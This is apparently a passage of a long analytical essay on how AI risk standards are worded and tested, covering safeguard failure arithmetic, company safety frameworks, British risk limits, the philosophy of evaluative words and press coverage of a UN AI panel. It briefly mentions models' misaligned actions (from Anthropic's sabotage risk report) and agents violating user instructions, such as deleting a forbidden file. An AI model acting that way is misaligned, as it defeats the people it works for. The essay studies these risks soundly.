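| Request | Attempts a year | Successes | Average damage per success | Expected harm a year |
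|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | $200 | $2 million |
| Malicious software | 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 1 | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |

The ten deaths are an average, because perhaps one success in 1,000 leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per life, ten deaths come to $132 million, so the rarest kind of request causes by far the most expected harm. To reduce that harm to the level of the scams, the safeguard would have to block about 99.985% of weapons requests.

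The number of attempts matters just as much. If attempts increase tenfold while the share the safeguard blocks goes from 99% to 99.5%, expected harm still rises fivefold. Risk management can therefore be "improving but insufficient", as the Safety Report puts it, while the risk grows.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 50% for 69 attempts and 95% for 300. A company that closes an account after five blocked requests keeps the chance at about 5% per account, although a determined attacker will open more accounts. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who finds a trick that works can usually reuse it and share it.

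A second filter that also blocks 99% would cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two fail independently. If the same attacks get past both, the rate stays at 1 in 100. Hansson points out that strong early barriers don't justify weak later ones. The *Titanic*'s builders trusted its watertight compartments, and it sailed with lifeboats for only about half of the people aboard.

Blocking more requests also inconveniences legitimate users. A filter that refuses everything stops all harmful requests but makes the model useless. Even a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of 50 million harmless biology questions leaves half a million unanswered. Whether a safeguard is adequate therefore depends partly on how much inconvenience to legitimate users is acceptable to prevent ten deaths.

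The choice of comparison can affect the result more than anything else. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If attackers using a model are expected to cause ten deaths, but nine in ten of them could have got the same help from a competitor's model, the marginal risk is one expected death.

Marginal risk is a bad standard for an industry, though. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. If ten developers in turn each release a model that raises the existing risk by 10%, each can call its own contribution small, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.6.

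### How companies word the standard

Companies often set their standard with an adverb or adjective. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy models with "High" capability until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". For "Critical" capability, the same condition applies even during development. The framework defines severe harm with a figure but sets no numerical limit on how probable such harm may remain.

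OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was still "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Much depends on the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who recommend which safeguards a model needs. This group is neither the public nor its representatives, to whom Lowrance assigned the judgment about acceptable risk.

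The wording now matters for a real model, because in September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. This suggests that the company is willing to spend computing power on protection. But the overhead doesn't show how many attacks the monitoring stops, so it can't show that the risk is sufficiently small.

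Anthropic has changed the standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The first version set out the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level", as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Version 3, from February 2026, instead describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". Anthropic explains that the overall risk depends on several developers, whereas its old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did.

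"Reliably low" is in some ways the better phrase, because "low" describes only the risk, not the benefits, and "reliably" seems to address the uncertainty that Möller, Hansson and Peterson wanted included. But neither word is defined by a number, and a standard for the industry doesn't specify when a single company has fallen short.

The companies' risk reports have the same problem. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Its first Risk Report under version 3 of its policy, in 2026, set out to evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk, given their capabilities and the company's precautions. A phrase like "very low" describes *R* but not *T*, so a reader who would tolerate one chance in a million can't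 tell whether the risk is low enough.

xAI did publish a number. Its August 2025 framework made it a condition of deployment that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. Outsiders with the same queries could check this, which is a real advantage. But the number limits only *f*. In the invented example above, a failure rate of 1 in 20 would let five weapons requests through each year instead of one, with 50 expected deaths instead of ten.

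### The British limits

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has published numbers for the risk itself. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it gives these guidelines for one person's risk of death from a hazard:

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's judgment |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Unacceptable except in unusual circumstances |
| Above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable except in unusual circumstances |
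| Between these limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

In the middle band, an employer must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, so being under the upper limit is not enough to satisfy HSE.

The risk limit for workers is ten times the limit for the public, partly because workers have some choice about their jobs and are paid for them. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* traces the distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk to a 1969 paper by Chauncey Starr, who proposed judging industrial risks by comparing them with the risks people already run in daily life. An AI-assisted epidemic would kill people who had never used AI, so the limit for the public is the relevant one.

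These limits don't transfer easily to AI, because they apply to the risk each individual faces. The protein-design system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Spread evenly over eight billion people, that risk is about 1 in 8 million a year for each person, which is well within the "broadly acceptable" band.

HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents at major industrial sites. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The estimated frequency of such an accident from the protein system is five times that limit.

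The second guideline is the more useful model for AI. It uses almost the same number of deaths as California's SB 53, but it also limits the yearly probability, which SB 53 leaves out. A company that estimated a 1% yearly chance of such an accident would know its risk was fifty times HSE's limit.

### When nobody knows the risk

AI developers can object that a new AI model lacks the decades of accident records that chemical plants have. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* makes a similar point about safety cases. It argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

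The objection is a good reason to doubt precise estimates of *R*, but people can still choose *T* before they can measure *R* accurately.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to apply a precise standard. Under HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000, a system fails if experts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack with 50 deaths between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, because that whole range is above the limit. If their range is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, the result is unclear, and the regulator needs a further rule about who has to prove what. But everybody can see that the question is open, which would be harder to see if the standard were only that risk be "sufficiently minimized".

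Stelling and colleagues give two more reasons to state a limit. A company without one still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is. A stated limit also shows when the company relaxes its standard. *ALARP and Acceptable Risk*, a newsletter post on industrial safety, says that nobody can define acceptable risk objectively, but that people still need to understand clearly which levels are acceptable.

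For some AI risks, even a range would be guesswork. Hansson describes how engineers handle such uncertainty. A bridge built with a safety factor of 2 can, by the engineers' calculations, carry twice the greatest load they expect. The factor covers unexpected loads and poor materials, and also errors in the theory and in the engineers' own work, which they couldn't express as probabilities. Stelling and colleagues recommend similar margins for AI, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. If specialists thought a model would become dangerous once it could do eight of the ten steps in making a weapon, the developer might require stronger safeguards at four.

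Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The builder calculates that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson would keep the lifeboats because the calculations may be wrong. This argument is persuasive for lifeboats, which are cheap compared with a ship, but without some limit on cost it would justify any precaution against any imaginable failure.

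A developer can also apply the standard to something testers can observe. It might promise to release a model only if ten specialists, after 1,000 hours of trying, can't get working instructions for a biological weapon from it. This promise specifies the attacker, the harm and the failure that would block release, and testers can check it without knowing how likely an attack is. They may still disagree about whether 1,000 hours is long enough.

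## Whether a finding with an evaluative word can be tested as fact

When ten specialists try to get weapons instructions out of an AI model, everybody can see whether they succeed. "AI misuse could cause severe harm" is harder to check, because "severe" expresses a judgment as well as a fact. If no observation could count for or against that judgment, a scientific panel perhaps should not put the sentence in a report. Philosophers of language disagree about whether anyone can separate the judgment in such a word from the fact, and philosophers of science disagree about what researchers should do with a sentence that contains both.

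### Could an outsider use the word?

On one view, people can in principle separate a thick term into two parts. "Rude" might combine a description (the act causes offence by showing a lack of respect) with a judgment (it is bad for that reason). A scientist could then study the description and leave the judgment to others. Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam thought the two parts could not be separated, because they saw a thick concept as a fusion of description and evaluation.

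The best-known argument for the fusion view comes from John McDowell, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with words such as "lewd". If "lewd" were a neutral description plus a judgment, someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and pick out exactly the things that other people call lewd, including new ones. But an outsider couldn't do that, because they wouldn't know which similarities between old and new cases matter, so no neutral description matches the word.

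The argument works better for some uses of "severe" than for others. Imagine a visitor who sees nothing bad about losing privacy and learns that people call two incidents severe: an attack that killed forty hospital patients, and a leak of a whole city's HIV test results. The visitor could classify another deadly attack just by counting the deaths. But they couldn't tell whether a leak of the city's library loans would also be severe without understanding why it is worse to expose people's diagnoses than their reading habits.

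Defenders of separability can reasonably reply that the descriptive part of a word may be incomplete. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that "distributively just" means, roughly, that a distribution is good because of certain features, without specifying which. The description and the evaluation are distinct, but an outsider still can't apply the term until they learn which features people think make a distribution good. "Severe" could work the same way if it means that a harm is very bad because of its size and effects, without specifying how much each counts. Some of the outsider's trouble may also come from these words' dependence on context, which even a non-evaluative word like "tall" shares.

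A finding that uses an evaluative word can be tested as fact if the word is defined in factual terms. If "severe" means that a single event kills at least 100 people, a reader can apply the word by counting deaths, without making a value judgment.

### Taking the judgment back

Väyrynen argues that the evaluation is a background implication and not part of the word's meaning, partly because of which sentences people avoid. Those who reject the idea that sexual restraint is good tend not to say "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" If the praise were part of what "chaste" asserts, it should disappear when the speaker denies or questions the assertion, but it seems to survive, as background assumptions usually do. Brent Kyle replies that objectors have other reasons to avoid these sentences. For example, "isn't chaste" tends to suggest "unchaste",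 and the question implies that somebody could be chaste.

Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested a related idea, that thick terms only suggest an evaluation, as "I ate some of the cookies" suggests "but not all". Speakers can take back such a suggestion without contradicting themselves, but they would contradict themselves if they called something a couch and then denied that it was furniture, because being furniture is part of what "couch" means.

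The researchers recruited 868 people and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a check that they understood "contradict". Each participant read one kind of sentence. In some, a speaker said Amy was rude but added that she wasn't saying anything negative about her, or said Amy was friendly but added that she wasn't saying anything positive about her. Participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). The experiment used six negative words, including "cruel" and "selfish", and six positive ones, including "honest" and "generous".

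| What the speaker took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that the words usually carry, such as "not all" | 3.04 |
| Praise of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise of someone's character | 6.22 |
| Criticism of someone's character | 7.21 |
| Criticism of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's meaning, such as "furniture" | 7.33 |

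Taking back the criticism in a word like "cruel" sounded about as contradictory as denying that a couch is furniture. Taking back the praise in a word like "honest" was easier, perhaps because people can easily imagine someone who is too honest but not someone whose cruelty is good. Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour treating the evaluation as part of the word's meaning, although on average the evaluation was slightly easier to take back than "furniture".

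The experiment is good evidence against the cookie comparison but much weaker evidence against Väyrynen's view. He agrees that a blunt denial sounds wrong, and relies on subtler cases, such as a person who enjoyed a carnival but hopes it will be lewd next year. The experiment didn't include sentences like that or the word "severe".

In *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*, Willemsen describes a further experiment with Judith Martens that is more relevant to scientific panels. A speaker called Jim's action cruel but added that she wasn't saying he should have acted differently. Participants' contradiction ratings were below the middle of the scale for every thick term tested, so most people apparently saw little contradiction. If "severe" works in the same way, a panel can call a harm severe without telling a government to act. That would fit the UN panel's mandate to be relevant to policy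 without prescribing it, although judging a person's past action is quite different from advising a government about what to do in the future.

In a commentary on Willemsen's article, Bianca Cepollaro warns that both sides of the debate can explain the main results. Those who think the evaluation is part of a word's meaning can say that participants tried to find a non-literal reading of an absurd sentence. Their opponents can say that the evaluation is only a habit, but one that is hard to break.

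### Mixed claims

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova asks what researchers should do with evaluative words, and tries not to take sides on how these words get their meaning. Her "mixed claims" are hypotheses about causal or statistical relations, with a value judgment in their definitions. This judgment can be moral, political, aesthetic or prudential (about what is good for a person).

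"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim, because researchers have to decide whether well-being is happiness, satisfaction with life or good functioning. "AI misuse could cause severe harm" is also a mixed claim, because researchers have to decide what counts as severe.

The choice of definition can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Whether more money improves well-being therefore depends on which of the two a researcher calls "well-being".

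Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science but sees two dangers. One is imposition, which happens when researchers use a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject. If economists measure a nation's well-being only by its balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, citizens who also care about trust and justice can object. A panel that measured the severity of AI harms only by deaths would similarly impose its standard on people who had lost their jobs or their privacy.

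The other danger is inattention, when researchers don't notice that they have made a value judgment. Alexandrova quotes a British Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Someone who believes this won't see that using cost-benefit analysis is a choice they should explain. Someone writing a risk report could make the same mistake by thinking that "severe" simply describes the data.

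Alexandrova's remedy has three steps. Researchers should state the value judgments in their definitions and measures, and acknowledge that there are alternatives. They should then check whether the finding holds on all the standards in dispute. If it doesn't, they should open the choice of standard to deliberation that includes the people it affects. She admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

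### Putting an "if" in front

Alexandrova rejects a simpler remedy, which is to state the finding as a conditional: "If severe harm means a single event that kills at least 100 people, then AI misuse could cause severe harm." The idea draws on Ernest Nagel, who distinguished between judging how far something meets a standard and endorsing the standard. Someone who writes the conditional does only the first.

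Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose what follows the "if", and that there are too many possible standards to try them all. Leaving the choice to philosophers or voters would also waste what scientists know about values. Developmental psychologists, for example, have good grounds for treating attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen what happens to orphans who grow up in institutions.

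Peters (2020) defends the conditional in *Values in science*. Researchers can choose a standard without endorsing it, for example because most people in a community accept it or because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers and voters can consult the psychologists' findings before they decide on a standard, so the research need not be wasted. Peters also thinks the conditional avoids both of Alexandrova's dangers. It prevents inattention because the "if" keeps the standard in view, and it avoids imposing the standard because researchers don't present it as the best one.

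Peters is right about inattention, but the conditional protects less well against imposition. If a well-known panel reports every year only on events with at least 100 deaths, a government that worries more about unemployment gets no finding it can use. Peters anticipates this kind of complaint and replies that research based on an obscure standard may deserve moral criticism but can still be perfectly objective. That may be true, but a panel whose job is to inform governments also has to be useful to them.

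Peters makes two further objections, which matter less to an author. He argues that the values in mixed claims play the same role as those that guide the choice of any research topic, so they aren't a special case. He also points out that these claims make science value-laden only if defining terms is part of science rather than a step before it.

### Counting hypersegregated cities

Risjord, Khalifa and Millson argue in *Thick Concepts and Impartiality* (2025) that even when values help to define a term, they need not and should not affect the evidence for claims that use it. Their example is "hypersegregation", a term the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton proposed in 1989 for an extreme form of racial separation in American cities.

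Massey and Denton analysed 20 measures of segregation and found that they fell into five dimensions: how unevenly a minority is spread across neighbourhoods, how rarely its members share a neighbourhood with the majority, how little space they occupy, how close they live to the city centre, and how tightly their neighbourhoods cluster together. The choice of what to include depended partly on values. Living near the centre, for example, presumably counted because minorities there often had the oldest and worst housing. A minority is classed as hypersegregated if it scores at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, on at least four of the five dimensions.

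Massey and Denton's preferred measure of unevenness is:

*D* = ½ Σ |*x<sub>i</sub>*/*X* − *y<sub>i</sub>*/*Y*|

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of minority residents in neighbourhood *i* and *X* is the number in the whole city, while *y<sub>i</sub>* and *Y* are the same figures for white residents. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and the northern one is home to 80% of its Black residents and 20% of its white residents. Then *D* is half of 0.6 + 0.6, or 0.6, which just reaches the threshold. This means that 60% of the Black residents would have to move for the two groups to be spread in the same way.

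Someone who approves of segregation would get the same result from this calculation as someone who disapproves of it. Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to the 2000 census and found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas, Hispanic residents in two, and Asians and Native Americans in none.

Risjord and colleagues distinguish definitions from indicators. A definition sets what a word covers, and values can shape it. An indicator is evidence that a particular case meets the definition. If those values also influenced the indicators, they would either leave the result unchanged, and so be irrelevant, or change it and make it less reliable.

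This is convincing for census data but less so when every available measure is likely to err in a known direction. *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* (Lewens, 2025) describes how Public Health England counted COVID-19 deaths. It first included everyone who died after a positive test, and later only those who died within 28 days of one. One of its directors said the agency chose the first rule to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic.

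Lewens treats these rules as definitions. But if a COVID-19 death is one that the virus caused, the rules are indicators, and officials chose the first because they thought an undercount would do more harm than an overcount. Investigators of the hospital attack would face the same choice. They could count all forty patients who died, or subtract the ten or so who would have died that week anyway. If "severe" began at 35 deaths, that choice would decide whether the attack was severe. The investigators could keep their own values out of the result by publishing both counts.

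### Reasons for a definition

Lewens goes further and argues that ethical claims can sometimes serve as evidence in science. His main opponent, the philosopher Heather Douglas, accepts that values help scientists decide how much evidence they need, but denies that values are evidence, because "wishing does not make it so".

Lewens replies that a good ethical argument isn't a wish. The number of people a vaccine could save, unlike the boredom of the laboratory staff, is a reason to test it on rats. If a hypothesis is partly ethical, good ethical arguments can support that part.

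Douglas could answer that scientists use ethics only to choose a definition, and that the hypothesis is then purely factual. Obesity, for instance, is defined as a body mass index of 30 or more. Health experts chose such cut-offs to identify people at high risk, but calculating a person's index takes only a scale, a tape measure and some arithmetic.

This answer doesn't cover research that aims to find the best definition. In 2012 Richard Frankham and colleagues compared definitions of "species" by how well they served conservation. If a definition splits animals into too many species, conservationists are less likely to mix small, isolated groups, which then become inbred. If it lumps too many animals together, conservationists are more likely to cross animals from very different environments, whose young may be poorly adapted to both. Frankham and colleagues recommended a definition that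 avoids both problems. Their argument combines facts about breeding with the aim of preserving wildlife, and critics can challenge the facts or the aim.

Someone could argue for a severity threshold in the same way. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 200 badly injured people a day, and death rates rise steeply once more arrive. A panel might then propose that an event is severe if it injures more than 200 people. Doctors can check the capacity figure, but more data on hospitals won't settle an objection that capacity is the wrong thing to care about.

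Lewens is right that a threshold can be more than a matter of taste. But his argument doesn't undermine the hypersegregation argument, because he mainly discusses how researchers choose a definition, while Risjord and colleagues discuss how researchers apply one.

### Is "severe" thick enough to cause trouble?

Some of these difficulties may not arise for words that are only loosely evaluative. Lewens points out that a claim about obesity can be mixed in Alexandrova's sense even if its content is entirely factual, provided that values guided the choice of definition. *A demanding test for thickly evaluative concepts in science*, the abstract of a 2024 conference talk, proposes a stricter standard. A concept counts as thickly evaluative only if evaluation and description are both part of its meaning and no analysis can split it into a plain "good" or "bad" and a neutral description.

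The abstract's example, "invasive species", passes the test, and the abstract doesn't claim that few scientific terms do. A US executive order defines an invasive species as an alien species that causes, or is likely to cause, harm to the economy, the environment or human health. If the term had failed, biologists could have used a neutral substitute and left "invasive" to policymakers.

"Severe" would probably fail the test, as the example of the storm over the empty ocean suggests. "Harm" is more difficult, and it is also the evaluative word in the definition of invasive species. The evaluation hardly matters when the harm is death, but it matters more if an AI system lets anyone imitate a living novelist's style. The novelist loses income and readers get cheaper books, so people may disagree about whether this is a harm at all before they ask how severe it is.

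### Advice for the author of one sentence

None of these philosophers discusses "AI misuse could cause severe harm", but their views imply different advice for its author:

| View | What the author should do |
|---|---|
| Separability | Replace "severe" with a description, such as a number of deaths |
| Inseparability | Explain the concerns behind "severe", because a number alone will not capture it |
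| Väyrynen | Tell readers if the word is meant neutrally, because they will assume that it isn't |
| Alexandrova | State the standard, try rival standards, and consult the people affected if the results differ |
| Peters | Write "If severe harm means ..., then ..." |
| Risjord and colleagues | Fix the definition, then choose measures only for their reliability |
| Lewens | Give reasons for the standard and let critics challenge them |
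| The demanding test | Find out whether a neutral substitute would do, and use it if so |

The disagreements about language make the least practical difference. Once an author has defined "severe" as "at least 100 deaths in a single event", investigators check the same thing whether the word's judgment is separable from its description, fused with it or only implied in conversation. Alexandrova and Peters disagree about how to handle the choice of standard, but both want it stated explicitly.

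A threshold alone doesn't make a claim that something "could" happen testable, because "could" is compatible with any probability above zero. The claim also needs a probability and a period. Suppose each year brings a 50% chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 100 people, and the years are independent. The chance of ten years without such an attack would then be about 0.1%, so ten years without one would be strong evidence against the claim. If the claimed chance were 1% a year, ten years without an attack would be 90% likely and would be almost no evidence against it. Researchers would then need indirect evidence, such as trials of how far beginners get with a model's help. This problem comes from the rarity of the event, and engineers who estimate the chance of a dam failure have it too.

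Such a test cannot determine which threshold to use. Suppose researchers establish that an attack could kill at most 500 people. The harm would be severe under the rubric in the expert survey, where that level starts at 100 deaths, but not under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. People using different standards could accept every measurement and still disagree about whether the harm is severe, and a more precise estimate would not resolve the disagreement. If the figure were 10,000, the harm would be severe under both standards, so readers could accept the finding without choosing between them.

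## How readers understand the words

A panel cannot control how readers understand its words, even if it chooses them carefully. Journalists wrote about catastrophe on July 1, 2026, the day the UN panel released its preliminary report, but much of their wording came from a press release rather than the report.

### From the report to the headlines

In the executive summary, the United Nations panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The sentence begins "Looking ahead" and gives no probability. Because it presents the gap as a cause, it implies that better risk management would reduce the danger.

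Later in the same paragraph, the panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. This is a much smaller claim, because an agent that deletes a file after its user told it not to has violated an instruction, but nobody would call that a catastrophe.

The press release combined the two ideas. It quoted co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or because of malicious users (United Nations, 2026). The missing guarantee was now about catastrophe instead of instructions, and the statement came from one member of the panel instead of the text the panel had negotiated.

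At the launch briefing that day, Bengio kept closer to the report and made points that the quotation in the press release leaves out. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said there were no known technical guarantees that AI would follow "our instructions, norms, or laws", then repeated the report's sentence about catastrophic outcomes almost word for word. When a journalist asked about urgency, he began by saying that progress was uncertain. It could stall as early as the next month, or it could speed up as AI systems take over more AI research, which he called "just one plausible scenario".

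Le Poidevin wrote for Reuters that AI was outpacing science and policy, "meaning there are no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm", and attributed the warning to the panel. Bengio had made these two points in separate sentences. Le Poidevin joined them with "meaning", which makes the first the reason for the second, and left out Bengio's condition about increasing capabilities.

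An Indian newspaper ran the Reuters story under a new headline, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026). "May" is a second hedge, since a risk is already uncertain, and "unchecked" adds a condition. The panel does warn about "rapid, unchecked deployment", but in a different sentence, about risks it calls "considerable".

Six days after the release, Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, told readers of the technology site eWeek that the panel had reached the "startling conclusion" that nobody can currently guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The article presents Bengio's statement as a finding of the report, which it dates to July 6 instead of July 1. It later quotes Bengio by name and describes AI's benefits at some length, so people who finish it get a fuller picture than people who see only the headline.

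| Text | Speaker | Claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The panel | A gap in risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes | The gap |
| Press release | Bengio | Science cannot guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm | As capabilities increase |
| Le Poidevin | The panel | There are no guarantees against catastrophic harm | None |
| Reuters headline | The panel's report | AI may pose catastrophic risks | If unchecked |
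| Shein's headline | "UN scientists" | AI could cause catastrophic harm | None |

The last headline is about as strong as the report's own sentence, because "could cause" and "may lead to" both express a possibility. The main difference is the cause of the harm. In the report, it is a gap between AI and the methods for managing it, which governments could try to close, while in the headline it is AI itself.

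UN News' *‘The science is here’* put Bengio's statement under the heading "Better world or catastrophic harm?", as if these were the only two possibilities. Its list of the panel's warnings accurately reports the sentence about agents and instructions but omits the one about catastrophic outcomes. UN News also reported that co-chair Maria Ressa considered the risks "already" too high. In the press release, Ressa called them too high when describing what would happen if the world kept to its present course. "Too high" is Ressa's judgment about whether the risks are acceptable, not a finding in the report.

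The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* kept Bengio's name and the condition about increasing capabilities, but listed the remark among "a few details from the preliminary report". Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, a claim closer to the report but still broader than one about violated instructions. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) did not mention catastrophe in its headline. These stories show how the wording can change, but they are too few to show how often the press changed it.

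The journalists had some excuse for treating Bengio's words as the panel's, because he is its co-chair and the United Nations put his statement in the official press release. At the briefing, Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. Under the report's disclaimer, however, no member is expected to endorse every point.

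### What a missing guarantee means

"Science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm" is easily misread as "scientists expect AI to cause catastrophic harm". If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe over some period, the common wordings make these claims:

| Wording | What it claims about *p* |
|---|---|
| AI may, or could, cause a catastrophe | *p* is above zero |
| Science cannot guarantee that it won't | Nobody can show that *p* is zero, or below some very low limit |
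| AI will probably cause a catastrophe | *p* is above 50% |

Someone who puts *p* at one in a million and someone who puts it at 60% can both accept the first two statements, but only the person at 60% can accept the third.

Experience alone can't easily guarantee that AI is safe. ChatGPT has been public for four years. Suppose AI has caused no catastrophe in that time and the yearly chance of one has stayed the same. Even if that chance were 53%, there would be about a 5% probability of four years without a catastrophe, so the record alone can't rule out a very high risk. A tiny risk would probably produce the same record.

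Bengio probably means that AI lacks the kind of assurance that other dangerous technologies have. Taken literally, his remark might seem trivial, because science can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall down either, but nobody would say that science "currently" lacks a guarantee it could never have. The United Nations panel makes a similar point when it compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised, independent assessment. Without such assessment, it writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The lack of this assurance is a real finding, and it would matter even if AI turned out to be harmless.

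Two regulators can correctly understand a finding that a product has not been shown to be safe and still make opposite decisions. One who requires companies to show that a product is safe before they sell it would treat the finding as a reason to stop the sale, while one who acts only on evidence of harm would see no reason to act yet.

The panel also includes one route to catastrophe in its list of evidence gaps. It writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to deliberately created pandemics, "remain poorly understood". The probability could therefore be high or low. A reader who knows only the headlines would not know that the panel had reported this gap.

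### When a worse outcome sounds more likely

Some misreadings come from readers rather than news coverage, because people don't always separate severity from probability. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) asked people what numbers they attached to probability words in medical scenarios. The answers depended on how severe the condition was as well as how common people thought it was. These influences are hard to separate because severe illnesses tend to be rarer than mild ones.

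*Communicating Environmental Risks* (Harris and Corner, 2011) reports three studies that varied the severity of an outcome without changing how common it seemed. People gave higher numbers to the same probability words when the outcome was more severe.

Readers count severity twice when they take the same probability word to mean a higher probability for a worse outcome. In a hypothetical example, a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 20% for a flood that would kill ten people, but 30% for one that would kill 1,000. The expected deaths are then two and 300, so the second flood seems 150 times as bad, although it would kill only 100 times as many people and the forecaster used the same word for both. If readers of AI reports do the same, calling an outcome "catastrophic" also raises the probability they infer from an accompanying "may".

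Strong words can also be useful. The US National Weather Service reserves the damage label "catastrophic" for its most urgent tornado warnings, because it wants people to take shelter. *The Influence of Consequence-Based Messages on Public Responses to Tornado Warnings* (Ripberger et al., 2015) tested similar hypothetical warnings on residents of tornado-prone areas. Those who read about worse damage were generally more likely to say they would protect themselves, though people may not act as they say they would. A tornado warning also gives particular people instructions for the next few minutes, whereas a minister who reads that AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes has no similarly clear action to take.

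The closest evidence on how readers understand "safe" comes from medicines. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration to judge whether a new drug is safe and effective, where "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2011) surveyed 2,944 American adults and found that a quarter believed the agency approves only drugs without serious side effects. Those people took approval to mean that a drug is safe in something close to the absolute sense, but most participants did not.

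The survey was part of a randomised trial in which some participants also read a short explanation of what approval leaves uncertain. They were more likely than the others to choose an older drug with a longer safety record over a new one. A sentence or two beside the product changed some people's choices, which is encouraging for anyone thinking of adding a definition to a report.

The participants in these studies read about illnesses, environmental hazards, tornadoes and drugs, so it is an inference that readers of AI reports react in the same way. The inference is plausible for the general public, but less so for specialists in ministries, who may know the subject well and have more time to check what a sentence means.

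### How 50 deaths replaced 50 deaths or serious injuries

Careless readers can misunderstand a definition even when it includes numbers. The definition in California's SB 53 covers the risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to over $1 billion in property damage. People who summarise the law tend to leave out parts of this definition.

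The synopsis in a document from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes catastrophic risks as ones that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". It omits serious injuries and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, both of which appear in the full definition on the next page.

Johnson's summary for the news site CalMatters, *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, made different changes, giving the threshold as "the death or injury of 50 or more people". It restores injuries but no longer requires them to be serious, and it changes "more than 50" to "50 or more". It also omits the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

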